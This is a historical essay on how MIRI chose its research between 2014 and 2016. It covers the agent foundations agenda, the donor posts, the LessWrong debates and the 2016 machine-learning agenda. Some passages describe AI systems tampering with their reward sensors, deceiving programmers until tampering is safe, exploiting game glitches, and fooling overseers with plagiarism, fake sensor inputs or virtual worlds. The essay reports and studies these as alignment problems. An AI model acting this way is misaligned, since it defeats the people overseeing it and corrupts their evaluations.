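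AIXI is also missing from its own list of possible worlds. The list contains only computable worlds, and AIXI is not computable, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will ever print another bit. The guarantee of accurate predictions therefore doesn't extend to a world with AIXI in it. An agent that could run would have trouble holding an exact model of its surroundings, because that model would have to include an exact model of the agent, which would take up as much room as the agent itself. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) put it this way: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later surveyed this mismatch between agents and their models at greater length.

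Solomonoff had answered three questions: which worlds are possible, how likely each one is to begin with, and how to score the agent. Soares and Fallenstein wanted new answers that would work for an agent that is part of its world. They asked which worlds contain a given algorithm and how to weight those worlds by simplicity. They objected to scoring the agent by a reward based on its observations, because such an agent can do best by taking over its own camera. Soares discussed the problems of learning about such a world and acting in it at greater length in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*.

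Scoring the world itself, rather than the agent's observations, creates another difficulty. Suppose the goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and the designers define diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. They then have to identify the carbon atoms in the agent's model of the world. If the agent later models the world with quantum physics, that model may contain nothing that obviously corresponds to an atom.

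Although the problem of realistic world-models is abstract, it doesn't assume a hand-written AI. A neural network doesn't run Solomonoff's procedure, but it is also part of the world it learns about, and one trained by reward might also gain by tampering with its camera. The only remark on such training in this part of the agenda is that punishing the agent for tampering would teach it to deceive its programmers until it could get away with tampering.

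### Systems that work for unknown reasons

Neither version of the agenda mentions neural networks or deep learning, and the phrase "machine learning" occurs only in the name of a conference in the bibliography. The closest example to an opaque network is a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to make an oscillator. The algorithm used the tracks of a circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The agenda concludes that extensive testing is not enough for a system that might one day outthink its programmers, and that people also need "a formal understanding of precisely why the system is expected to behave well".

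MIRI's 2014 research agenda divides understanding an AI system into knowing exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and knowing why this particular system would solve it. The second part had to wait until somebody had a practical design, so MIRI began with the first. Its program therefore put off the question of how to understand a particular machine, which is where the opacity of neural networks would matter most.

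The closing discussion comes closest to the deliberate-bet defense. The authors wrote that systems built from "poorly understood heuristics" might reach superintelligence for reasons that people don't quite understand, but that anyone was unlikely to be able to align them then. Much of their research, they said, aimed to make sure that theoretical understanding came first. Trained networks fit this description, but the authors were worried about methods without an adequate theory, whether or not anyone could read the program. Their other example, in the same paragraph, was causal reasoning about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An engineer can read every line of a program that reasons this way. The authors were troubled that such reasoning gives the wrong answer in cases like the dilemma against a copy, yet might be good enough to produce a smarter-than-human system.

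They also explained why they were starting early. They acknowledged that superintelligence was "still firmly in the domain of futurism" and that their work might turn out to be irrelevant, but they thought that making no preparations would be a much greater risk. In the first version, they asked readers to imagine the chagrin if, in a few decades, people urgently needed a mature theory of correctable AI and the field had made no progress. This argument for starting before anyone knows what AGI will consist of applies to any architecture.

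### Changes in the wording

Between the first version and the revised text, the authors made several claims more cautious and at least one broader:

| Subject | First version | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of the largest part | An architecture "alignable in the first place" | One that "can at least be aligned with some end goal" |
| What must come first in safety-critical work | "the theory" | "certain theoretical insights" |
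| How much the theory would help alignment | "drastically easier" | "markedly easier" |
| Whose problems the research addresses | "an intelligent system embedded within reality" | "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" |

The first row supports the defense, because the phrase "alignable in the first place" implies that some architectures can't be aligned, though the authors didn't say which. The last row counts against it, because research that applies to almost any advanced AI isn't a way to avoid one kind.

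The paper became a chapter in a Springer anthology in 2017, and its abstract gives a reason for focusing on basic theory that appears in neither version of the report: "little is known about the design or implementation details of such systems". MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the web page that introduces the agenda and its supporting papers, gives the same reason. This was mainly a change of emphasis, since the authors had already mentioned the lack of working designs as a reason for choosing theoretical problems. Still, it differs from the deliberate-bet defense, in which MIRI rejects a likely design, because MIRI was saying that it didn't know what the design would be.

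### An objection on LessWrong

Soares announced the agenda on LessWrong and answered questions there. One reader enjoyed the paper but doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the machines existed. He thought safety and capability had to develop together, and that an agenda with no plan for following or joining capability work might need revision. In his experience, even a primitive prototype helped immensely in thinking about safety.

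Soares agreed that a prototype of a generally intelligent system would be immensely valuable, but replied that nobody had one and that it would be imprudent to neglect safety until somebody did. Returning to the chess example, he said that a computer makes it far easier to write a chess program, but that Shannon's theory was still great progress over Poe's confusion, and people could work it out without a computer. The two men disagreed mainly about whether the AI of 2014 could serve as a prototype.

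Another reader argued that general intelligence might be nothing more than a growing collection of learned shortcuts, as it seems to be in the brain, with no ideal solution for them to approximate. The reader also pointed out that people were already building candidates for AGI, such as CogPrime, which combines many learned procedures. Soares replied that he saw such systems as useful tools with little chance of becoming an AGI that improves itself. He wrote that the solution would take more than a bigger database of common sense or "deeper neural networks", because nobody yet understood some parts of the problem. He didn't think current systems were close enough to AGI for practical safety work on them to be likely to matter later.

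This forecast about capability, which Soares gave as a reason for not working on existing systems, fits the critics' account better than the defense. But he also granted that people could probably reach general intelligence by piling up shortcuts, or by something like evolution, and said that the result would be much more likely to be unfriendly. He compared a design that people understood to the airplane, which flies without feathers because its designers understood the physics. He preferred such a design because he expected it to arrive sooner than an evolved AI and to be safer. His comments don't show whether he would have chosen it for safety alone.

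### The agenda and the five claims

Soares and Fallenstein supported the opacity claim in a general form. They thought that people probably couldn't align systems that worked for reasons nobody understood, although they never applied this to neural networks by name. They connected this view with their research in the same passage, which supports the choice claim, but only partly, because their explicit tests for choosing problems don't include this reason and because a lack of theory was a broader complaint than the opacity of a trained network.

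The alternative claim also has some support, in the search for an architecture that people could align and in Soares's comparison with the airplane. But the authors hoped the theory would help people "design and evaluate" practical systems. A builder would want help with design, but help with evaluation would also suit a predictor who has to deal with somebody else's network.

The agenda's only support for the expectation claim is its concession that poorly understood systems "might" reach superintelligence, and Soares's comments on LessWrong make neural networks sound less promising than the defense requires. The agenda does not support the odds claim. It expresses more doubt about fully solving the problems than about making progress on them, but it gives no estimate of success and refers to "promising inroads", a phrase people don't usually use for a long shot.

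## The explanation given to donors in 2015

MIRI raised money in the summer of 2015 with a series of blog posts about its research and plans. Bensinger, then MIRI's outreach coordinator, said in a newsletter that he wrote the posts with Soares. The Future of Life Institute reprinted the newsletter as *MIRI News* (2015). The most important post is *MIRI's Approach* (2015), which Soares posted on MIRI's blog on 27 July and on LessWrong, as So8res, three days later. It is MIRI's fullest explanation from these years of how it chose which problems to work on, and unlike the agenda, it discusses deep neural networks by name.

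### A circuit that became a radio

Soares argued that much of the danger from superintelligence comes from people building systems they don't fully understand. He wrote that many researchers were already doing this, making deep neural networks more capable without a theory of why they worked so well or "a solid idea of what goes on beneath the hood". He didn't think this did much harm in 2015, since trial and error had produced many useful applications, and he noted that other researchers were developing transparency tools and better theory. But he thought the designers of a superintelligent agent would need great confidence in its safety before they first ran it in the real world, and that trial and error could not provide that confidence.

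Soares used the same example as the agenda, an oscillator that Bird and Layzell's genetic algorithm had made by turning a circuit board into a radio. He said the circuit ignored the board's capacitors, which a human engineer would have used, and instead amplified the signal from a nearby computer. The circuit scored well, but it would have stopped working in a room without a computer.

Soares then imagined that Bird and Layzell had wanted a circuit that would work on any board. A cautious team might first try the algorithm on a simulated board with every feature they consider relevant. Nobody thinks of radio reception, so the simulated tracks can't receive signals. The algorithm produces a proper oscillator in every trial, and the team decides that it is reliable. Then they run it on a real board, and it builds a radio. Even a million more simulated trials wouldn't have warned them, because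 the simulation would still have lacked radio reception. Soares expected a smarter search to find many more solutions that its designers had not considered. He repeated the agenda's conclusion that testing is "essential, but not sufficient", because designers also need to understand why the search should produce only satisfactory solutions.

The experiment is good evidence that tests can miss things, but weaker evidence about opacity, because a genetic algorithm is a short program that anyone can read. A physical property of their board surprised Bird and Layzell, and they could not have learned about it by reading the algorithm more carefully. They could learn about it from the finished circuit, and somebody evidently did work out how the circuit functioned, which is the difficult step with a large neural network.

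David Krueger made this point in a comment on the LessWrong post, writing that researchers understand the methods of machine learning fairly well but not the solutions those methods find, which is "what really matters from a safety perspective." He expected learning algorithms to gain more autonomy and their results to become more opaque. His comment is closer to the deliberate-bet defense than Soares's own wording is, but he was commenting as a reader, not explaining MIRI's decisions.

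Another reader asked if there were other examples, since MIRI cited this one so often. Soares replied that it was the first that came to mind, and that he had written all the texts that used it. He suggested a 1997 paper by Thompson and a 1994 paper by Yaeger. Kaj Sotala warned him that always citing the same case makes it look isolated.

### The box and the diamonds

To find gaps in its understanding of machines that didn't exist yet, MIRI asked what it would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", and then applied three of the four tests from the agenda. The main simplification was to assume unlimited computing power. If people still can't write the program, they are missing an idea that faster hardware won't supply. Soares divided the open problems of AI on this basis, into those that people can solve by brute force but not yet in practice, and those that they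 can't solve even by brute force. MIRI worked on the second class.

His example of the first class is an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A programmer with a computer the size of Jupiter can use the methods of Solomonoff and Hutter. The computer treats every program up to some length as a possible description of the box, and carries out the plan with the highest predicted score. If the box asks 100 questions and gives a point for each correct answer, that plan is to answer all 100 correctly.

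The computer needs only these programs' predictions of the score, so it doesn't have to work out how any of them represents a cat. This is also why Soares made the box indestructible. If the computer could open the box and set the counter to a million, that plan would score higher than 100 correct answers, and the computer would choose it.

Suppose the programmer wants the same computer, which also controls some robotic factories, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The computer has to model the world, predict what each plan would do to it, and rank the results. One apparent solution is to replace *R*(π) in AIXI's formula, the reward a policy would earn, with *D*(π), the amount of diamond it would create.

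But the computer can read *R*(π) directly from a program's output, because each program predicts the reward. *D*(π) isn't part of the output. The programs predict what the computer's cameras and other sensors will report, and any diamond would be represented somewhere in their internal workings.

Two programs can predict exactly the same pictures of the same gray lump. One keeps a list of atoms, with the element and position of each, and a short routine can go through the list and count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbors. The other describes the lump with the equations of quantum mechanics and has no list of atoms, so the same routine finds nothing and reports that the lump contains no diamond. The programmer can't forbid the second kind of program, because it may be the better description of the world. So the computer needs a model in which it can identify carbon atoms, even after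 it has learned that atoms consist of smaller things. MIRI didn't know how to write a program that could do this, even for a computer of unlimited size.

People seem to manage something like this, though nobody had turned their method into an algorithm. Soares suggested that they start in the middle, with things like rocks and other people, and later discover that these are made of atoms, without ever being sure that they have reached the lowest level.

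An easier option is to have a supervisor press a button whenever the machine does something that looks useful for making diamonds. The programmers can mark the button's signal by hand as the thing to maximize, and the problem becomes like the one with the box. Soares didn't think this would always be good enough for a machine much more intelligent than its supervisor.

Soares called the programs on the computer's list "opaque" because the computer can't look inside its own hypotheses, whereas the complaint about neural networks is that their builders can't understand what is inside them. The two problems can occur separately, since Solomonoff's method has the first even though its inventor wrote down exactly how it works and people have proved theorems about it. So the diamond example can't be an argument for clean mathematics over neural networks, because the defect it exposes is in the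 clean mathematics. Soares thought the problems were related, and suggested in a footnote that solving the first would help people understand reasoning that programmers can inspect. A solution might be useful for neural networks too, because someone who wants a trained network to make diamonds also has to find out where it represents them.

### The footnote on deep learning

In another footnote to MIRI's post, Soares called deep learning "a very powerful and exciting tool" for problems that people already knew how to solve by brute force but that had been "wildly intractable" until a few years earlier. He placed such problems in the first class, which he considered important for making AI more capable but less urgent for aligning it. In terms of his chess analogy, deep learning resembles the practical chess programs that came after Shannon had described how to play perfectly.

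This footnote makes it unlikely that Soares had overlooked deep learning. He left it to others because he saw it as a practical way to solve a problem of the first class, not because it was opaque. MIRI would still have had this reason to work on something else if every weight in a network had been clearly labeled.

The distinction also doesn't exclude research on what happens inside a trained network. A computer the size of Jupiter could run a digit-reading network on every possible picture, but its programmer could not tell it to find the best explanation of the results, because nobody has defined a good explanation exactly. By Soares's criterion, this looks like a problem of the second class. Only the crowding test counts against it, since he had just written that many researchers were working on transparency tools.

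### Neutrality between architectures

Soares told readers that MIRI set aside other routes to superintelligence, such as copying a human brain into a computer, but did "not further discriminate between different types of AI software systems". He admitted that his way of choosing problems rested on the controversial claim that the solutions would help people design safer AI "regardless of their architecture". He spent the rest of the post defending that claim.

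He supported the claim mainly with the example of probability theory. He thought researchers could have made good progress on neural networks without it, but would have had trouble saying when their methods work. Under Bayes's rule, for example, a reasoner multiplies its earlier probability for a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the new evidence. A reasoner that starts by giving probability 0 to the hypothesis that a coin is biased will still give it probability 0 after a thousand heads in a row. Someone who knows the theory can check many kinds of learning system for zeros like this and identify what a system will never be able to learn. MIRI's researchers suspected that equally large parts of the theory of AI were still missing.

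If Soares meant this seriously, he was promising donors that MIRI's research would be useful even if the first AGI was a neural network, so MIRI was not betting against neural networks. He came closest to giving opacity as the reason for MIRI's choice of work after the story of the radio, when he wrote that the research program aimed to provide "the tools needed to inspect and analyze smarter-than-human search processes". This links a danger he had just illustrated with deep neural networks to MIRI's research, and it supports the choice claim better than anything in the agenda. But it doesn't show a bet against neural networks either, because tools for inspecting a system would suit Rice and Manheim's predictor and are useful for a system that somebody else has built.

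Other remarks in the post suggest a preference about design. Soares set brain emulation aside partly because he expected any highly reliable AI to need "at least some components built from the ground up for safety and transparency". He also hoped that programmers would eventually "develop solutions that they deeply understand". Yudkowsky had told Amodei something fairly similar in 2013, when he was willing to accept a learned vision system as part of a design that people understood. Soares's remarks support the alternative claim, but only for some components, and they leave room for neural networks in the others.

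The analogy with probability theory also has a limit that Soares did not discuss. Researchers in 2015 already had probability theory, and by his own account many of them still had no solid idea of what was going on inside their networks. So a theory can help with every architecture and still leave a trained network hard to understand. If the first AGI were a neural network, its builders might learn from MIRI's theory which properties to look for, but someone would still have to find them among the weights.

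Soares gave no sign of thinking that the research was a long shot, although he was asking for money and so had a reason to sound hopeful. He wrote that people are bad at predicting technology but have often worked out the theory of something decades before they needed it. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had a theory of computation before there were computers. Mathematicians ran into paradoxes about probability for hundreds of years before Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave it proper foundations. Soares was "confident" that MIRI's approach pointed toward some of the central difficulties.

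### Jacob Cannell's objections

The longest argument about the post took place on LessWrong with Jacob Cannell, who had written there about the brain as a universal learning machine. Cannell denied that ignorance about neural networks was the danger. He granted that anybody could download an optimizer and train a network without understanding it, but he didn't think such people would build an AGI. He compared a good researcher to the manager of an army of engineers, who needs to understand the whole project at a high level but not every detail.

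Cannell also thought MIRI misunderstood the subject. Traditional computer scientists look for exact solutions, but he saw machine learning as more like computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations and test which ones look right. He wanted to approach safety the same way. Researchers could start with a hundred childlike AGIs, see which designs behaved best, and continue with those as the population became larger and more intelligent. He suggested keeping them in a simulated world, where they would not know anyone was testing them.

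He also had doubts about the brute-force criterion. A computer with unlimited power will try to predict the distant future in enormous detail, and it is almost impossible to say what is valuable in such a complicated model. Children learn about the world and acquire values together, starting from something small, so he thought it might be easier to begin there.

Soares answered that he wasn't looking for exact solutions. Even AIXI has to guess what its environment is like, and he would be "astonished" if the answer to the world-model problem didn't involve a lot of statistics. He also couldn't see how extra computing power would make anything harder, since a programmer can always leave it unused. Sotala replied that assuming unlimited computing power might still lead researchers to look for solutions in the wrong place. AIXI can use one true model of everything, so it would be a serious problem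 if atoms disappeared from that model. A machine with limited computing power would have to switch between several models, some coarse and some detailed, and would only need to connect "carbon atom" in one to the matching pattern in another. Sotala thought anyone building an AGI would have to solve this problem anyway, and that experiments in machine learning were probably the best way to do so. Steinhardt, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, added "+1" in agreement.

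On testing, Soares simply endorsed a reply by another commenter, Eli Sennesh, who wanted proof that a safety property observed in a weak system would still hold once the system had more resources. Sennesh was more optimistic than MIRI about getting this from ordinary learning theory, which can sometimes guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a system will err in at most a fraction ε of cases. The usual form of this guarantee assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the training examples. Yudkowsky had rejected that assumption in 2013, in his argument about the barrel.

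Cannell then wrote that if the brain is an efficient design, the first AGI will probably be an artificial brain. He asked whether MIRI's theory would cover machines like that or only certain types of AGI, and if so, which. The question bears directly on the deliberate-bet defense, because a firm answer would have shown whether MIRI wanted to understand any AI that people might build or to find a different kind. Soares replied that he didn't have time to respond to everything, and he took up another point.

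Soares chose to address Cannell's remark that the most interesting solutions are often too complex for formal analysis. He compared this to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of logical statements with many improvised rules. Their builders could have said that the world is full of special cases and that nothing neater would ever work, but he argued that they would have been wrong, because Pearl and others then developed graphical models, such as Bayesian networks. These methods were still approximations, but people understood much better what the methods were approximating. Soares believed that AI needed several more such advances.

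Soares then imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected that the programmer could explain how to set up the system and show him how it would discover general relativity from a lot of data. He wasn't sure what Cannell expected, but wrote that Cannell might think the programmer would say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

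This is valuable evidence because Soares considered the exact situation at issue in the deliberate-bet defense, in which somebody builds an AGI out of a neural network and can't explain it. The defense holds only if MIRI gave this a serious chance. Soares mentioned it as something that Cannell might believe, and said he strongly expected something else. His own prediction doesn't exclude neural networks, since a system that learns from a lot of data could well be one, but he expected its builders to understand it.

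Cannell didn't defend the big neural net either, but he disputed the history. He said graphical models had replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and neural networks were the first method to replace them almost everywhere. He thought a team of the best simulation engineers could build a world-model out of thousands of specialized approximations, and that machine learning could produce most of these automatically. But he thought the model would also have to simulate human minds to plan anything worthwhile, and by then its builders would already have a brainlike AGI. His programmer from the future would use many kinds of neural networks and would have "pretty detailed knowledge of what the circuits are doing". Soares and Cannell disagreed about how people would reach AGI, but both expected its builders to understand it.

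### Reasons in the other posts

Bensinger addressed the choice of research more directly in MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact*, published on 10 August. He told donors that MIRI concentrated on aspects of general reasoning that nobody understood well, "while explicitly avoiding safety research focused on present-day AI systems". MIRI certainly avoided this research deliberately, but the reason he gave, in parentheses, was that it was more crowded and more likely to happen without MIRI. He didn't write that present-day systems were too opaque to be worth the effort. Six years later, Bensinger himself gave roughly the deliberate-bet defense.

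Four days after Bensinger's post, *What Sets MIRI Apart?* (MIRI, 2015) answered a question that Soares said people kept asking that year: how could MIRI's research matter when Google was obviously going to build a smarter-than-human AI with artificial neural networks? If MIRI had chosen its research because it considered neural networks too opaque to align, this answer was a natural place to say so.

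Soares said his answer was much the same as a year earlier, when people had asked how the research could matter if nobody knew what AGI would consist of. He said MIRI was developing basic tools, comparable to probability theory, that were likely to make AGI more transparent, verifiable and stable "across a variety of different architectures". He didn't accept the premise about Google. He expected smarter-than-human AI within the century but not within the next decade, and it wasn't obvious to him "when smarter-than-human AI systems will be developed, or how, or by whom". He listed companies' existing work on the transparency of deep neural networks among the things that distinguished their safety research from MIRI's.

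MIRI therefore told donors who asked about neural networks that the research would be useful whether or not they were right. Soares wrote that the tools would help every group in the industry, though he added in the next sentence that MIRI wanted to make it easier to design general-purpose reasoners "from the ground up", which sounds like the alternative claim.

In MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), Soares considered the view that the algorithms behind intelligence are so complex and indecipherable that people won't be able to program them for centuries. He replied that human ancestors separated from their nearest relatives only 2.8 million years ago, too recently for evolution to have added anything extremely complicated. He concluded that intelligence is something "we will be able to comprehend and program into machines". He didn't mention neural networks or discuss the possibility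 that people might program intelligence into machines without comprehending it.

On its fundraiser page, MIRI (2015) wrote that its current agenda was "not the only way" to approach the problem. It set five fundraising targets and promised that with $6 million it would begin to divide its researchers into several groups working "from very different angles". Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, asked about this under *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (2015), Soares's copy of the appeal on the forum. Soares replied that MIRI hadn't decided on a second approach. It might try to reduce alignment to the problem of predicting human behavior, as Paul Christiano had proposed, or it might choose projects that would interest people working in modern AI or computer security, to build stronger links with academia. He asked which approaches Wei Dai considered most promising.

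Wei Dai answered that progress was so fast that neural networks seemed likely to become the first form of AGI, and that several others on LessWrong agreed. New grants were already paying for research on making neural networks safer, but he knew of no team studying what would happen when an AGI of this type became very powerful and its values differed slightly from people's. He wanted MIRI to fund one. His suggestion weakens the argument from crowding because, as far as he knew, nobody was working on this long-term problem with neural networks.

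The fundraiser brought in about a tenth of the $6 million, but MIRI was gaining some experience with machine learning. In *Final fundraiser day*, Soares introduced Patrick LaVictoire, who had joined in March after doing applied machine learning at Quixey, and Jessica Taylor, who had joined on 1 August. The following year, MIRI added a second agenda, on machine learning systems.

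## The 2016 agenda for machine learning systems

In 2015, Wei Dai asked MIRI to fund a team to study what happens when an AGI made of neural networks becomes very powerful. Less than a year later, MIRI assigned half of its own researchers to a similar question. Jessica Taylor announced the program on MIRI's blog on 4 May 2016. In July, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, described the program's eight research problems. The program is usually called AAMLS, after the paper's title.

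### Why MIRI opened a second program

Taylor gave recent progress in deep learning as one reason for the program. She thought it suggested that relatively simple approaches inspired by neural networks "can be very powerful and general". MIRI would therefore begin to examine what follows if techniques similar to those of 2016 "succeed in creating AGI". She also hoped to find out whether early safety work on such systems was practical.

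Taylor's other reason was collaboration. Breakthroughs in machine learning had drawn attention to AI safety, and she expected machine learning researchers to find the new problems easier to connect with their own work than logical uncertainty or game theory. She credited Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano with many of the initial ideas, and thanked Amodei and Steinhardt, who had argued against Yudkowsky in the 2013 conversation, for their advice.

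Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and research fellow Andrew Critch made up half of MIRI's team, and they planned to spend most of their time on the program for at least a year. Soares confirmed the division in August, in MIRI's strategy post for 2016 and 2017. About half of the research effort would go to the new agenda and the rest to agent foundations. Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey would also work on the new problems, while Soares and Yudkowsky would divide their time between these problems and writing. Soares named the chance to draw machine learning researchers into alignment as one of several reasons for the program. He expected modest progress and found it hard to say whether a program so new would produce any breakthroughs. (Progress was slow, and MIRI set the agenda aside in 2017.)

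The announcement also bears on the expectation claim. Taylor wrote that MIRI's general research was "agnostic" about when AI would match people at general reasoning, and "about whether or not such systems will resemble present-day machine learning (ML) systems". MIRI had therefore not ruled neural networks out, and it would hardly have committed half its researchers for a year to a possibility it considered remote. The announcement is better evidence that MIRI gave such systems a serious chance than Muehlhauser's spoken remark in 2013 about a kluge.

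But this evidence dates from 2016. Taylor pointed to progress in "recent years", so MIRI may have changed its mind since December 2014, when Soares told LessWrong readers that current systems were probably too far from AGI for safety work on them to matter. Being agnostic is also not the same as expecting AGI to be built from neural networks. If MIRI did not know what form AGI would take, its older research prepared for several possibilities, as Soares had told donors in 2015, and is harder to describe as rejecting a likely design.

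### Three assumptions about future AI

Taylor explained the program to a general audience at the EA Global conference in 2016, and published the text the following February as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The program was based on three assumptions. The first was that future AI systems would probably look like more powerful versions of current ones and still rely heavily on something like deep learning. The second was that AGI would probably arrive fairly soon, perhaps within two decades. The third was that people should build what Taylor called task-directed AGI, and could already make progress on how to do so.

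A task-directed system carries out a fairly concrete job, such as building a million houses or curing cancer, with some human help in working out what the job means. Taylor contrasted this with a more ambitious system, told to learn human values and do whatever people would approve of after enough reflection. She hoped that task-directed systems would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, so that people could work on the other kind without hurrying.

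Taylor wasn't confident that all three assumptions were true, but she thought they were plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. In notes to the MIRI text, she gave reasons why someone who doubted the assumptions might still do the work. Someone who expects AGI to look quite different from current machine learning might study the machine learning parts because they are easier to study now and unlikely to become irrelevant. Someone who expects AGI to take a long time might concentrate on the early scenarios because they are more urgent.

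Taylor imagined future systems by taking the tasks that machine learning researchers already worked on, supposing that scores on them kept rising, and asking what would go wrong. Her colleagues' paper gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If the reward is the score in a video game, a weak learner has to play the game. A stronger one may find a glitch that gives it endless points, and it will then ignore everything the programmers cared about. Steinhardt and Amodei had expected in 2013 that making a system more capable would remove many dangerous failures, but in this example greater capability causes the failure.

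### A classifier that knows when to ask

One of the eight problems, inductive ambiguity identification, concerns a learner whose training data leave the right answer open. Taylor and colleagues retold an old story, which they called a parable, about a neural network that the US Army built to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well after little training that the researchers became suspicious. In the training images, all the Soviet tanks were in sunshine and all the American tanks were under clouds, and the network had learned to measure brightness. In the May announcement, Taylor used a version in which the images showed tanks on cloudy days and no tanks on sunny days. The machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich told the team about a similar case in his laboratory, where a classifier identified bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, which varied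 from day to day.

The network's brightness rule fitted every picture in its training data. Taylor and colleagues wanted a learner that would detect that this data included no Soviet tanks under clouds, and would request human input before relying on its rule. One existing method they reviewed was "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK), which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008. A KWIK learner keeps a list of every rule that still fits the data. It gives an answer when all the rules produce the same one, and otherwise requests the answer from a person.

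Suppose the learner starts with four rules. A picture shows an American tank if

- the tank has an American shape,
- the picture is dark,
- the tank has an American shape and the picture is dark, or
- the tank has an American shape or the picture is dark.

All four rules fit the training pictures. Someone then shows the learner an American tank in sunshine. The shape rule and the "or" rule classify it as American and the other two classify it as Soviet, so the learner asks which it is. The person answers "American", which eliminates the darkness rule and the "and" rule. The next picture shows a Soviet tank under clouds. The shape rule classifies it as Soviet and the "or" rule classifies it as American, so the learner asks again. The answer leaves only the shape rule, after two questions and no mistakes.

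The same reasoning works for any finite list of rules, provided the right rule is on it and the person's answers are always correct. Whenever the remaining rules disagree, the person's answer eliminates at least one of them, so a learner that starts with *N* rules asks at most *N* − 1 questions. In the more general version from Taylor's talk, the right answer is a probability, and the person's label is like the toss of a coin weighted by that probability. The learner fails if it ever gives a probability that is wrong by more than a small amount ε. It may decline to answer and see a label instead, but not too often.

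This guarantee holds even if the new pictures don't resemble the old ones. Taylor and colleagues imagined that the Soviets hear about the classifier and start disguising their tanks. Ordinary statistical guarantees then no longer apply, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2013 with the barrel example. The KWIK learner would make more queries for a while.

Researchers only had efficient KWIK methods for very simple sets of rules, such as short lists. A network with 79,400 weights, like the digit reader described earlier, can fit its training pictures in a vast number of ways. These would probably give different answers for almost any unusual picture, so the learner would ask for help almost constantly. The method also fails if the right rule is not among those the learner considers. A learner that had only the darkness rule would label the sunlit American tank Soviet without asking for help. Taylor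 and colleagues proposed extending KWIK to neural networks, but it was an open question what guarantees the extended method could offer.

This problem has little to do with opacity. Even if the darkness rule were a single line of code that an engineer could read, the engineer could not tell from the training pictures whether it was the right rule.

### Imitation and oversight

A learner that asks for help in doubtful cases could go further and do only what a trusted person would have done with time to think. Taylor and colleagues called this robust human imitation. One way to train an imitator is with a generative adversarial network, in which a second system is trained to distinguish the imitator's work from a human's. The imitator improves only as far as the second system can tell the two apart. If the second system can detect errors in grammar but not in content, the imitator will learn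 to write grammatical sentences that may be wrong. Taylor and colleagues were also unsure that imitation would work for hard tasks, because imitating an engineer designing a new jet engine might require a detailed model of her mind, and building that model could be harder than designing the engine.

In informed oversight, a person judges what the system does. If people reward a program for writing good novels, it could fool them by plagiarizing an obscure book, even if it is much less intelligent than they are, because copying a book is easier than finding the original. Christiano had suggested training the program to produce a report with the novel, listing the works it had drawn on. Taylor and colleagues considered this promising, but they did not know what form the report should take if the program might also cheat in ways nobody had thought of.

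The authors discussed the opacity of neural networks under this heading, calling the networks "a well-known example of powerful but opaque components of ML systems". If supervisors could see the system's reasons, they would not have to judge its actions in isolation. The authors reviewed several approaches, including pictures of what a network has learned, simple approximations of how it treats cases similar to a given one, and models that people can read from the start, such as Bayesian networks and short lists of rules. They thought greater transparency was "a good first step", but noted that nobody had yet dealt with a system that could manipulate its supervisors.

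This passage supports the opacity claim and names neural networks, which the 2014 agenda never did, but it is rather mild. Yudkowsky, one of the four authors, had written in 2008 that neural networks "cannot easily be rendered unopaque". In 2016, he and his colleagues presented opacity as a difficulty within one of eight problems, on which other researchers were making some progress. They did not write that it made alignment hopeless or that people should build AGI some other way.

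### Goals that leave something out

In *New paper*, MIRI's July post introducing the report, Bensinger grouped the problems by how much freedom the system would have. Work on three of them is meant to make the system safer by keeping people involved, with the system asking them questions, imitating them or working under their oversight. The other five are for cases where nobody can supervise the system.

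The problem of generalizable environmental goals resembles the diamond example of 2015. Suppose a robot should put a sandwich in a room, and its designers check the result with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button. The robot could produce all the right readings without a sandwich by placing a photograph of one in front of the camera, putting a rock on the scale and fooling the person. Taylor and colleagues suggested having the system record how it represents the world when a sandwich really is in the room, and then aim for similar situations. It would judge similarity by the features that help predict its later observations. The photograph and the sandwich look the same to the camera now but would look different if it moved, so those features should distinguish them.

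A cleverer robot could defeat this by connecting its sensors to a virtual world that showed a sandwich from every angle forever. The agenda tentatively proposed allowing only features that change slowly. Just before the robot connected itself, it could still have looked around and found no sandwich. If its features cannot change suddenly, the virtual sandwich should still count as very different from a real one.

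Research on conservative concepts addresses the problem of odd objects that satisfy a definition. In one example, designers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask it to make more screwdrivers. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may allow extremely small screwdrivers, which are cheap to make but useless. The strictest rule allows only the original 10,000. The designers want something in between, but Taylor and colleagues weren't sure that this had a precise meaning. Bensinger compared the idea with ambiguity identification by imagining a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and considers cooking the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguities would ask whether cats are food, while a conservative one would assume they aren't.

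Impact measures would penalize a system for side effects. For example, a system that builds a house for a homeless family should not tear down the neighbors' houses for materials. Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed predicting how the world would look if the system did nothing, and penalizing it for any difference from that prediction. But this would also penalize the changes a home makes to the family's life, so the system might build the house and keep the family out. Taylor and colleagues suggested exempting any effect caused by the finished house itself, although the system would then escape a penalty if it designed the house badly and the house collapsed.

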